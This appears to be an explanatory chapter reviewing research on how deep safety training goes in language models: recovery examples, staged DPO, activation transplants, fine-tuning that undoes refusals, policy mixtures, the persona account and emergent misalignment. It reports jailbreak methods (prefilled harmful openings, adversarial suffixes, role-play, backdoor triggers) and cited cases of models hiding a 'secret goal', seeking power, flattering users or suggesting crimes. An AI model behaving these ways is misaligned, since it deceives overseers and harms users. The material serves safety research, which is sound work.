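Qi and colleagues did this with "safety recovery examples", which consist of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In the example they print, the answer begins a first step, then switches abruptly to "I cannot fulfill your request".

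They made 256 such examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on them. Half the time, the model was trained on the refusal alone, and otherwise it learned to produce the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the rest of the model's behavior stable, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the replies the model already gave.

When the reply began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. When it began with five, the share fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. The model improved even on tests that didn't start its reply for it. On one set of harmful requests, varying the sampling settings until the model gave a harmful answer had worked 84.3% of the time, and now worked 1.0% of the time. Adding an optimized string of characters to AdvBench requests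 had worked 65.6% of the time, and now worked 19.0% of the time. Both methods rely on getting the model to start a harmful answer, so it makes sense that learning to stop one would help. The new model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Young's analysis helps explain why such training can work so well. It adds a penalty for failing to turn back from harmful beginnings taken from a fixed collection, so the signal no longer depends on how often the model writes them. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to a penalty of weight $\mu$ is to raise the log-odds of a recovery word, such as "Sorry", by $\mu$. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of turning back at a given token, a weight of 5 raises it to 13%, and a weight of 7 raises it to 52%. The weight has to be larger where the base model is even less likely to turn back.

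The KL penalty hardly resists this change, because it averages over the model's own replies, which rarely have such beginnings. Young warns that deeper safety may still reduce fluency or knowledge, since it requires more total divergence. Qi and colleagues found little sign of this on benchmarks. The model's score rose from 46.3% to 46.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 25.5% to 25.2% on grade-school maths. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies, it fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

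### Staged preference training

Developers can also deepen the effect without adding new kinds of examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed only the order of DPO training and the model it measures departures from. They took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the safety training, so that any safe behavior would have to come from their own. The method has three steps:

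1. For each request in the data, the untrained model writes a reply. The pair counts as easy if that reply is closer in meaning to the safe example than to the unsafe one, and hard if it is closer to the unsafe one.
2. The researchers sort the pairs into three groups by difficulty and train on the easiest group first. Within each group, they gradually let in harder pairs.
3. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model, from which DPO limits further departures.

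To measure how far into a reply the effect of safety training extends, the researchers took 200 unsafe replies from held-out data and calculated the suppression of each token. Suppression is how much safety training lowered the natural logarithm of the token's probability, given the request and the earlier tokens in the reply.

Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO gave an average suppression of 3.3, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. Staged training raised the average to 9.0, which makes a token about 8,100 times less likely. So even ordinary DPO appears to reach well past the opening, as expected, since it trains on complete harmful replies. The increase from staged training may come largely from the third step, because moving the reference lets each stage take the model further from where it began.

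Suppression shows that certain harmful words became less likely, but not what the model writes instead. Kumar and colleagues also started the models on a harmful answer and measured how often they went on to cause harm:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

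These improvements are substantial, but even when a model gives the words of one harmful answer thousands of times less probability, it can apparently still write a different harmful answer.

The study also tested types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. For these, staged training reduced the harmful response rate from 29.7% to 7.5%. For the more common types, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the reduction was larger for the rarer types, which is true in percentage points. In proportion, both rates fell by about three quarters, and the rate remained higher for the rarer types.

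### How far recovery training reaches

Lyu and colleagues showed how much the choice of training contexts matters by fine-tuning three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests and refusals. The first copy was trained to refuse immediately after the request, the second to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and the third to return to refusing after a response that began as a refusal and then turned into 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives the share of harmful continuations when the harmful text was 25 or 100 tokens long.

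| Context before the refusal in training | Harmful from the start, 25 | Harmful from the start, 100 | Harmful midway, 25 | Harmful midway, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Harmful midway | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

After more training on plain refusals, the model still continued harmful answers at least three quarters of the time. Training on answers that were harmful from the start helped a lot with such answers and somewhat less with answers that turned harmful midway. Adding answers of the second kind to the training closed most of the remaining gap. The effect also weakened when the harmful text was longer than any in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed broadly the same pattern.

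Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakening over longer distances. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests, while a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61% of the time. But fifty steps of ordinary instruction training cut that version's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged. At regular intervals, a program copies the unfinished reply, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply and gives the refusal instead. On unmodified Gemma 2 9B, this produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker instead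 of generating extra text. The classifier caught at least 99.7% of harmful answers at that depth and flagged no more than 2% of replies on seven harmless benchmarks.

The marker alone changes what the model writes, so the model must be able to use at least some of the information the classifier reads, though classifiers can sometimes read information a model never uses. The information also lasts longer than the trained behavior. After 1,000 steps of instruction training, the classifier still caught over 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens. For Qi and colleagues, 256 recovery examples were enough, perhaps because the model could already recognize harm and only had to learn to refuse at a point in the answer where it had never practiced refusing.

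Models handled half-written harmful replies poorly largely because their training lacked such contexts, and a few hundred examples could fix much of the problem. But the examples helped less when the harmful text was longer or appeared somewhere new, so a developer can't assume that training on one missing context will fix similar ones. This omission was also unusually easy to find and correct, because anyone can cut a harmful answer short and attach a refusal, while it is harder to write examples for a situation that nobody has thought to test.

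## What remains of the base model inside the post-trained one

About 250 examples taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to break off harmful answers, and 100 examples of another kind were enough to make it write them on request. Because so few examples can change the behavior in either direction, post-training may leave most of the base network in place and add only a thin change on top. Researchers have looked for the base model's concepts inside aligned models, transplanted its internal states into them, and trained aligned models further to see how fast the old behavior returns. The thin-change description is roughly right for many released models, but some training methods produce a change that is much harder to undo.

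### Features that carry over

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of these vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often match something a person can name, such as sarcasm or secrecy.

A dictionary of features learned from a base model usually describes the post-trained model well too, which suggests that post-training doesn't rebuild the network's internal vocabulary. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder, which learns such a dictionary, on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction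 and measured how well the model still predicted web text. The base autoencoder did almost as well as the chat one, though it needed more features per token. Results were similar for a small Qwen model but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest.

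These tests have limits. Kissane and colleagues left out very large activations (under 1% of the total), which the autoencoders couldn't rebuild in the opposite model. They also worked mostly with web text, where a chat model should differ little from its base version, although about 50 chat instructions gave a similar result. A reconstruction can also be good overall but miss the small part of the activations that decides whether the model refuses. The researchers ask what makes chat models refuse if the activations are so similar.

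Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite this reuse, along with a direction in activation space that marks the Assistant character and already exists in base models. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than features the model learns during post-training, in which case researchers would mostly find reused ones, whatever the true proportion. Earlier studies reported concepts with no direction in the base model, but some of these may be artifacts of the method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

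As early as 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied models on artificial, rule-generated tasks and described fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes this line of research as finding that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities and rarely creates new ones.

### Putting base activations into an aligned model

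Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested whether the base model's internal states are enough to bring back its behavior. They gave the same text to a base model and its aligned version, replaced the aligned model's activations at the output of a chosen layer with the base model's, and let the aligned model's remaining layers finish the prediction. Because they did this at every token of the prompt and the reply, the setup is equivalent to a hybrid network with lower layers from the base model and upper layers from the aligned one.

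If the switch comes after the last layer, almost the whole network is the base model, so base behavior there would be unsurprising. The interesting measurement is how early the switch can come and still undo the training. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and six pairs of models:

| Aligned model | Depth at which refusals fall halfway to the base rate | Refusal rate at its lowest |
|---|---|---|
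| Llama 2 7B Chat | 31% | Almost zero |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 35% | About half the original |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 58% | Smallest drop, to the base model's high rate |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75% | About half the original |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 88% | About half the original |

Llama 2 and Mistral lost half of the effect on refusals while about two thirds of their layers still came from the aligned model. Random noise of the same size left Llama 2's refusal rate at 98%, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the loss.

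The refusal rates leave out broken replies, such as loops and gibberish, which matters most for Llama 2. With a switch after layer 10 of 32, it refused 28 requests, down from 97 before the switch, complied with 34 and produced broken text for the other 38. More than half of the lost refusals therefore turned into broken text. The other five models stayed mostly coherent.

Other trained behaviors also weakened, but at different depths, so it would be misleading to give a model a single "depth of alignment". Tülu keeps much of its refusal training until late in the network, but a switch at 19 to 25% depth was enough to make it flatter users as the base model does. On questions about seeking power, most of the other models came to seek it in 60 to 80% of their answers. Qwen2.5 14B was again an exception and still declined power about 70% of the time, more often than its base version did.

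The training recipe seems to matter more than the paper's main results suggest. In a controlled experiment, Sharma and Trivedi trained two base models to refuse, using between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. All the models refused at least 99% of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a switch after layers 12 to 20 (of 32) undid the LoRA training. After full fine-tuning, the model kept refusing until the switch reached layer 30 or 31 in three runs, and at every depth in the other two. Where it stopped refusing, it mostly wrote broken text. In Qwen2.5 7B, no switch undid the full fine-tuning in any of five runs. These results conflict with the paper's general claim that the later fine-tuned layers can't restore what training installed, since a few of those layers evidently sometimes can.

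A successful transplant also doesn't prove that the post-trained model kept the knowledge, because the transplanted activations can carry the answer. Some of the tests used a model that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. Inserting the original model's activations at an early layer raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 31% to between 63% and 66%. But when the original model read each question with the options in a different order, the stitched model usually chose the letter that was correct for the reordered version, so the answer came from the transplanted activations. An intervention that used no outside activations recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy from 31% to 49%.

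The same caution applies to refusal. A stitched model's lower layers come from the base model. If it complies, that shows that the aligned model's upper layers can still process base activations, but not that the aligned model would ever produce such activations by itself.

Training can make a model more resistant to these transplants. With the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply stitched at layer 10, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 54.8% of harmful requests. Training it to recover from the transplant raised this to 95.4%. Training on the safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues raised it to 96.9%, even though those examples involve only text and no change to activations. But on Llama 2, no trained defense kept refusals above 5% when the stitch continued through the whole reply.

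### Which data further training erodes first

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility of post-training by the amount of data behind it. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller post-training data and $D_3$ a still smaller set for further fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. (The paper's formula for this quantity has the opposite sign from its description, which is the version used here.) Their theorem states that both measures rise as $D_3$ grows, with

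$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". For Olmo 3, $k$ would be about 130, so the model's fit to its post-training data would worsen roughly 130 times as fast as its fit to its pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

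The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes the model is an ideal compressor of all three datasets pooled, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, developers run post-training last, and it dominates a model's chat replies even when it makes up less than 1% of the data. The theorem also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts hold most of the probability.

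Dataset size alone doesn't produce the factor $k$. Suppose pretraining supplies 1,000 texts, post-training 10 and further fine-tuning one, with no text in common. Adding the last text lowers the share of every earlier text from 1/1,010 to 1/1,011, so encoding each one takes 0.0014 more bits, whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The factor also depends on how the datasets overlap and how they distribute their probability. Ji and colleagues call their assumption about that distribution the theory's main limitation.

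They tested the idea in two ways. In the first experiment, they saved a model at three points during SFT and had each version answer new prompts. They then trained each version on the others' answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets, with gaps from 0.0002 to 0.096. They interpret this as resistance to moving away from pretraining. But the two directions use different texts, and the earlier versions' answers may simply be easier to predict.

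The second experiment trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and became less safe than the others before the decline leveled off. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Elasticity would predict these results, but because the second stage trained the models directly on the bad behavior, the experiment can't distinguish a return toward pretraining from ordinary learning of the new data.

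### Harmless data and the first few tokens

Harmless training data makes for a cleaner test, because it doesn't push the model toward harmful replies directly. Qi and colleagues, who had undone Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training with six steps on harmful data, also fine-tuned the model on harmless data. They again compared ordinary training with their constraint on the first few tokens, which works by reducing the training weight of any token whose probability has already risen too far:

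$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the current model. The weight starts at 1. The strength $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token about seven times as likely as before, its weight is 0.04 if it is among tokens two to five and 0.90 if it comes later. The model can therefore keep learning the later parts of the new replies while its openings stay close to the original model's.

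| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before | After ordinary training | After constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as an absolutely obedient agent | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with its trigger present | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Training the model to summarize dialogues made it considerably more harmful, although the task didn't require harmful behavior. That looks more like a return of base behavior than anything in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Still, training on thousands of direct answers may also teach a model to answer everything. Gemma's harmfulness barely changed after training on the same harmless data, staying below 3%. In one case, Llama's maths score after training was modestly lower with the constraint, at 37.4%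 rather than 41.7%.

### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of why trained behavior reverses. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that its reply is acceptable, then calculate how one step of SFT changes it. The change has two parts. A "driving force" depends on the new training data, and a "rebound force" depends on the model's current predictions. In the simplest version, which ignores spillover between different contexts, the rebound at one position in a reply is

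$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{-})^2.$$

The reply will be acceptable with probability $\pi^{+}$ and unacceptable with probability $\pi^{-}$. The probability that the next token is $i$ is $\tilde\pi_i^{+}$ among acceptable replies and $\tilde\pi_i^{-}$ among unacceptable ones. A negative force lowers the alignment score.

If a model refuses 95% of the time, always with the same first word, and spreads its harmful replies evenly over ten first words, the rebound is −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about −0.95. If the refusals also used ten first words equally often, the rebound would be only −0.09. Refusals that always start with the same word should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones.

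To check this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on narrower sets scored lower on safety. They also lost safety faster from the same starting level in the next stage of training, even when that stage used only general instruction data unrelated to safety. These results are consistent with the formula, but the experiments don't measure the forces, which the researchers consider intractable to compute at this scale. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

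The formula has no term for pretraining. Each SFT step lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts and raises the probability of the training text. The rebound is the first of these effects, and the two cancel if the model already matches the data. Misaligned models should therefore rebound too. The researchers tested models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training (emergent misalignment), and a few steps of training on benign replies removed most of the misbehavior.

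Training also has effects that remain after the trained behavior has been reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behavior, reversed it until the score was close to the original, and then trained them on it again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior. This held for safety, misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews. Two models can thus behave alike on a test but differ in how easily they change. Post-trained behavior, like base behavior, can be recovered after it has been removed.

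### Recoverable behavior and active behavior

The experiments recover the base model's behavior by replacing activations or changing weights, and neither happens when an assistant simply encounters an unfamiliar situation. They therefore don't show that the base model is still operating beneath the post-trained behavior, or that its behavior will appear where post-training covered little.

How easily fine-tuning can remove a behavior is separate from how widely the behavior applies. Suppose model A protects confidential messages in every setting, but ten steps of fine-tuning would remove this behavior. Model B protects them only in chat windows, but would keep doing so through 10,000 steps. A removal test would rank B as more deeply trained, but A is the better choice for managing a company's email, as long as nobody retrains it.

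Some of Sharma and Trivedi's other results suggest that partly restoring the base model's activations often isn't enough to bring back its behavior. When they moved the activations only halfway toward the base model's, refusals didn't change. When they transplanted activations for the prompt alone and let the model write its reply normally, Llama 2 7B kept refusing at every depth. Tülu and Qwen2.5 7B refused less, but the effect was weaker than with the full transplant. These experiments all used harmful requests in a chat format, which safety training covers well, so they don't show how close the two models' activations already are in contexts it doesn't cover.

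There is also direct evidence that a trained change can affect how a model processes unrelated text, even if the change is easy to detect and perhaps easy to reverse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares models' activations before and after training on a single topic, using the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference was enough to identify the topic. When the researchers amplified that difference in a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke with lines about high-growth stocks. They caution that such narrow training may be a poor guide to ordinary chat training, and mixing in pretraining data removed most of the effect.

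The recovery experiments clearly show that post-training doesn't erase the base model's tendencies in many released models, so those tendencies could reappear in contexts that post-training didn't cover. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test the released models in those contexts without modifying them.

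## Post-training as a choice among behaviors learned in pretraining

A base model can continue the same request in the voice of a patient tutor, a bored forum user or a swindler, because its training text contains all three. Since post-training leaves much of the base network in place, it may work mainly by changing how likely each of these behaviors is, without changing the behaviors themselves. If so, what a model does in a context that post-training didn't cover depends on which behavior post-training favored and what that behavior involves in that context.

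### Weights on fixed policies

The idea has a simple formula:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a conditional policy that gives a probability to every reply $y$ for every prompt $x$, and it can behave very differently on different kinds of prompt. The weights $w_i$ add up to one. In the purest version of the theory, training changes only the $w_i$.

Suppose a base model mixes two policies, with 70% of the weight on policy A and 30% on policy B. Policy A admits its mistakes everywhere, while policy B admits them in chat but hides them when it uses software tools. If the training data consists only of chats, both policies give the trained replies with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds between the policies by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 1, so the split stays at 70/30 regardless of the number of examples.

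Now suppose A gives each trained reply with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. Each example triples the odds in favor of A, so ten independent examples multiply them by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Odds of 7 to 3 become about 138,000 to 1. A small dataset can therefore shift the odds almost entirely toward one policy if the two differ on its prompts, but even a huge dataset can't shift the odds between policies that respond to its prompts in the same way.

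Reinforcement learning compares policies by their reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a mixture in which training can change only the weights. They write each weight as $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

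where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. They prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that began with more weight pulls further ahead of the others.

This second result means that reinforcement learning can amplify the pretraining prior. Take three policies with weights of 63%, 27% and 10%, where the first two always earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the third has shrunk to 1%, the split between the first two has moved from 70/30 to about 84/16, although the reward never distinguished them. (The KL-penalized optimum would preserve the 70/30 split.)

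### Building a mixture on purpose

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a mixture of this kind in Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question with a label in front, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They used SFT on 1,500 transcripts to teach the model two policies. Under the first, the model begins its replies with "I am Alice", answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. Under the second, it calls itself Bob and does the reverse. After SFT, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

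Next they applied reinforcement learning to A-labeled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labeled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labeled ones. The questions differed only in their labels, and the original Gemma got about 65% of them right, so the model had not lost the ability to answer. Training on B-labeled questions had the opposite effect.

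Two larger versions illustrate ways in which a developer's training could fail to generalize:

- **Task coverage.** With six labels, A to F, the researchers created 20 policies, each of which answers under a different set of three labels and refuses under the others. Reinforcement learning on A, D and F selected the one policy that answers under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.
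- **Time.** The labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions shifted 81% of the replies to the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions shifted 96% to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who retrained such a model every year on recent tasks would see it improve on those tasks but still fail on the next year's.

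Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial". None of the three policies in the time experiment answers 2027 questions, so selecting among them could not have produced an answer. Spillover from the trained questions could still have taught the model to answer every question, as the original Gemma did. It did not, which is the more informative result. The researchers got similar results with three other models, with two different question sets in place of the labels, and with English and Chinese reasoning in place of the names. But in each case SFT had only just taught the model to refuse. The experiments show that training can select among policies that are already cleanly separated, but leave open whether ordinary pretraining produces such policies.

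### Characters as policies

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026 as an account of what the policies in a real model might be. In this account, a base model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they credit earlier writers including Jacob Andreas, who described language models as models of agents in 2022, and the pseudonymous writer janus, who described them as simulators the same year.

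Under the theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. Suppose a malicious programmer slips a security flaw into half of the programs they write for customers, and an honest one does so in one program out of a hundred. Each example of a slipped-in flaw then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the customer asks for flawed code, both programmers will probably write it, so the example barely changes the odds. Experiments that Marks and colleagues cite fit this prediction. Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but not when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Developers now use such explicit requests, a method called inoculation prompting, to keep bad behavior in training data from spreading to other situations.

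Some other evidence comes from behavior that developers had no obvious reason to train. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The theory easily explains these mistakes, since most characters in pretraining text are human.

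Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, ending with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide the goal. Its visible answer was an ordinary, friendly description of its approach to conversations.

This is not good evidence that the model had a hidden goal, because the half-written sentence required one and the model only had to supply a plausible ending. The choice of paperclips is more revealing. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal. Apparently the model completed the sentence with what its pretraining text had taught it about AIs with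 secret goals. (A later section covers attempts to change that text.)

### How complete the persona account is

The persona selection model is looser than the mixture formula because it allows post-training to refine the Assistant as well as select it. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is roughly a Bayesian update about who is writing the text. As evidence, they point to features that seem to be new in post-trained models, which often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In another study they cite, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn abilities from scratch.

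They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character is enough to explain an AI assistant's behavior. One extreme view is that the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. They don't think current evidence decides between these views.

One of their examples, between the two extremes, shows how a product could deceive people without a deceptive character. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who lies. Or it could usually simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denials are sincere, and Alice never answers those questions. In the mixture formula,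 the switch is part of a single conditional policy that contains both characters, so a developer who examined only the characters would find them honest.

The theory could also become less accurate as post-training grows, because more training gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues say they did not notice this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible in the future.

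### The Assistant Axis

If post-training selects the Assistant from characters that the base model already knows, the base model's activations should already represent it. In a study that Anthropic describes, researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average difference between the activations for the Assistant and those for the other characters. This axis closely matched the direction along which the characters' activations varied most. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were at the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bohemians were at the other.

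The base versions of some of these models had a very similar axis, with the Assistant's end corresponding to human roles such as therapist, consultant and coach. This is good evidence that post-training places the Assistant within an existing range of characters, though it doesn't show that every trait of the Assistant comes from those characters.

When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, the models more readily adopted other identities, and some invented human names and careers. Keeping the activations within the range typical of the Assistant roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to prompts that use role-play to get around safety training, without reducing the models' abilities.

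Some conversations move a model along the axis without any such intervention. In thousands of simulated long conversations, the activations stayed near the Assistant's end when the user wanted help with code, but drifted steadily away when the user described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Llama gradually took on the role of a romantic partner and then responded supportively to the user's hints at self-harm. Keeping its activations within the normal range prevented this.

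A model far from the Assistant's end isn't necessarily dangerous, since only some of the distant characters often complied with harmful requests. The study used simulated users, so it doesn't measure how often real conversations go wrong, but it does show that the chat format alone doesn't keep a model in the Assistant character. The models may have drifted because their post-training included few such conversations, or because emotional users elicit a different character, and these explanations are hard to separate.

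### Bad code and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most studied test of these ideas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented insecure code as material for a security course.

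Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and also trained each one on secure code for comparison. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
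| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect.

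Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. A reward conveys little information, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Literal Bayesian updating can't fully explain these results. If each insecure program multiplied the odds of a malicious character by only 1.1, 6,000 of them would multiply the odds by about $10^{248}$, and the model would almost always be malicious. But GPT-4o gave malicious answers at most a fifth of the time. One possible reason is that a policy of writing bad code but otherwise behaving well fits the training data as well as general malice does, so how often each appears depends largely on the prior. Another possible reason is that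 a network changes gradually and training ends before the shift is complete.

### A darker character or a weaker Assistant

In the persona explanation, bad training data strengthens a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared the model's features before and after the bad training and found one that became more active in every misaligned model, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misbehavior.

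In July 2025, Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argued that the bad training instead erodes earlier post-training, so the model returns to its base behavior. The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and a misaligned model made by further training the instruct model on insecure code. The base and misaligned models gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the instruct model gave that answer a much lower probability. Giordani also calculated the average difference between the instruct and base models' activations on insecure code at each layer. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers and moved toward the base model in the later ones.

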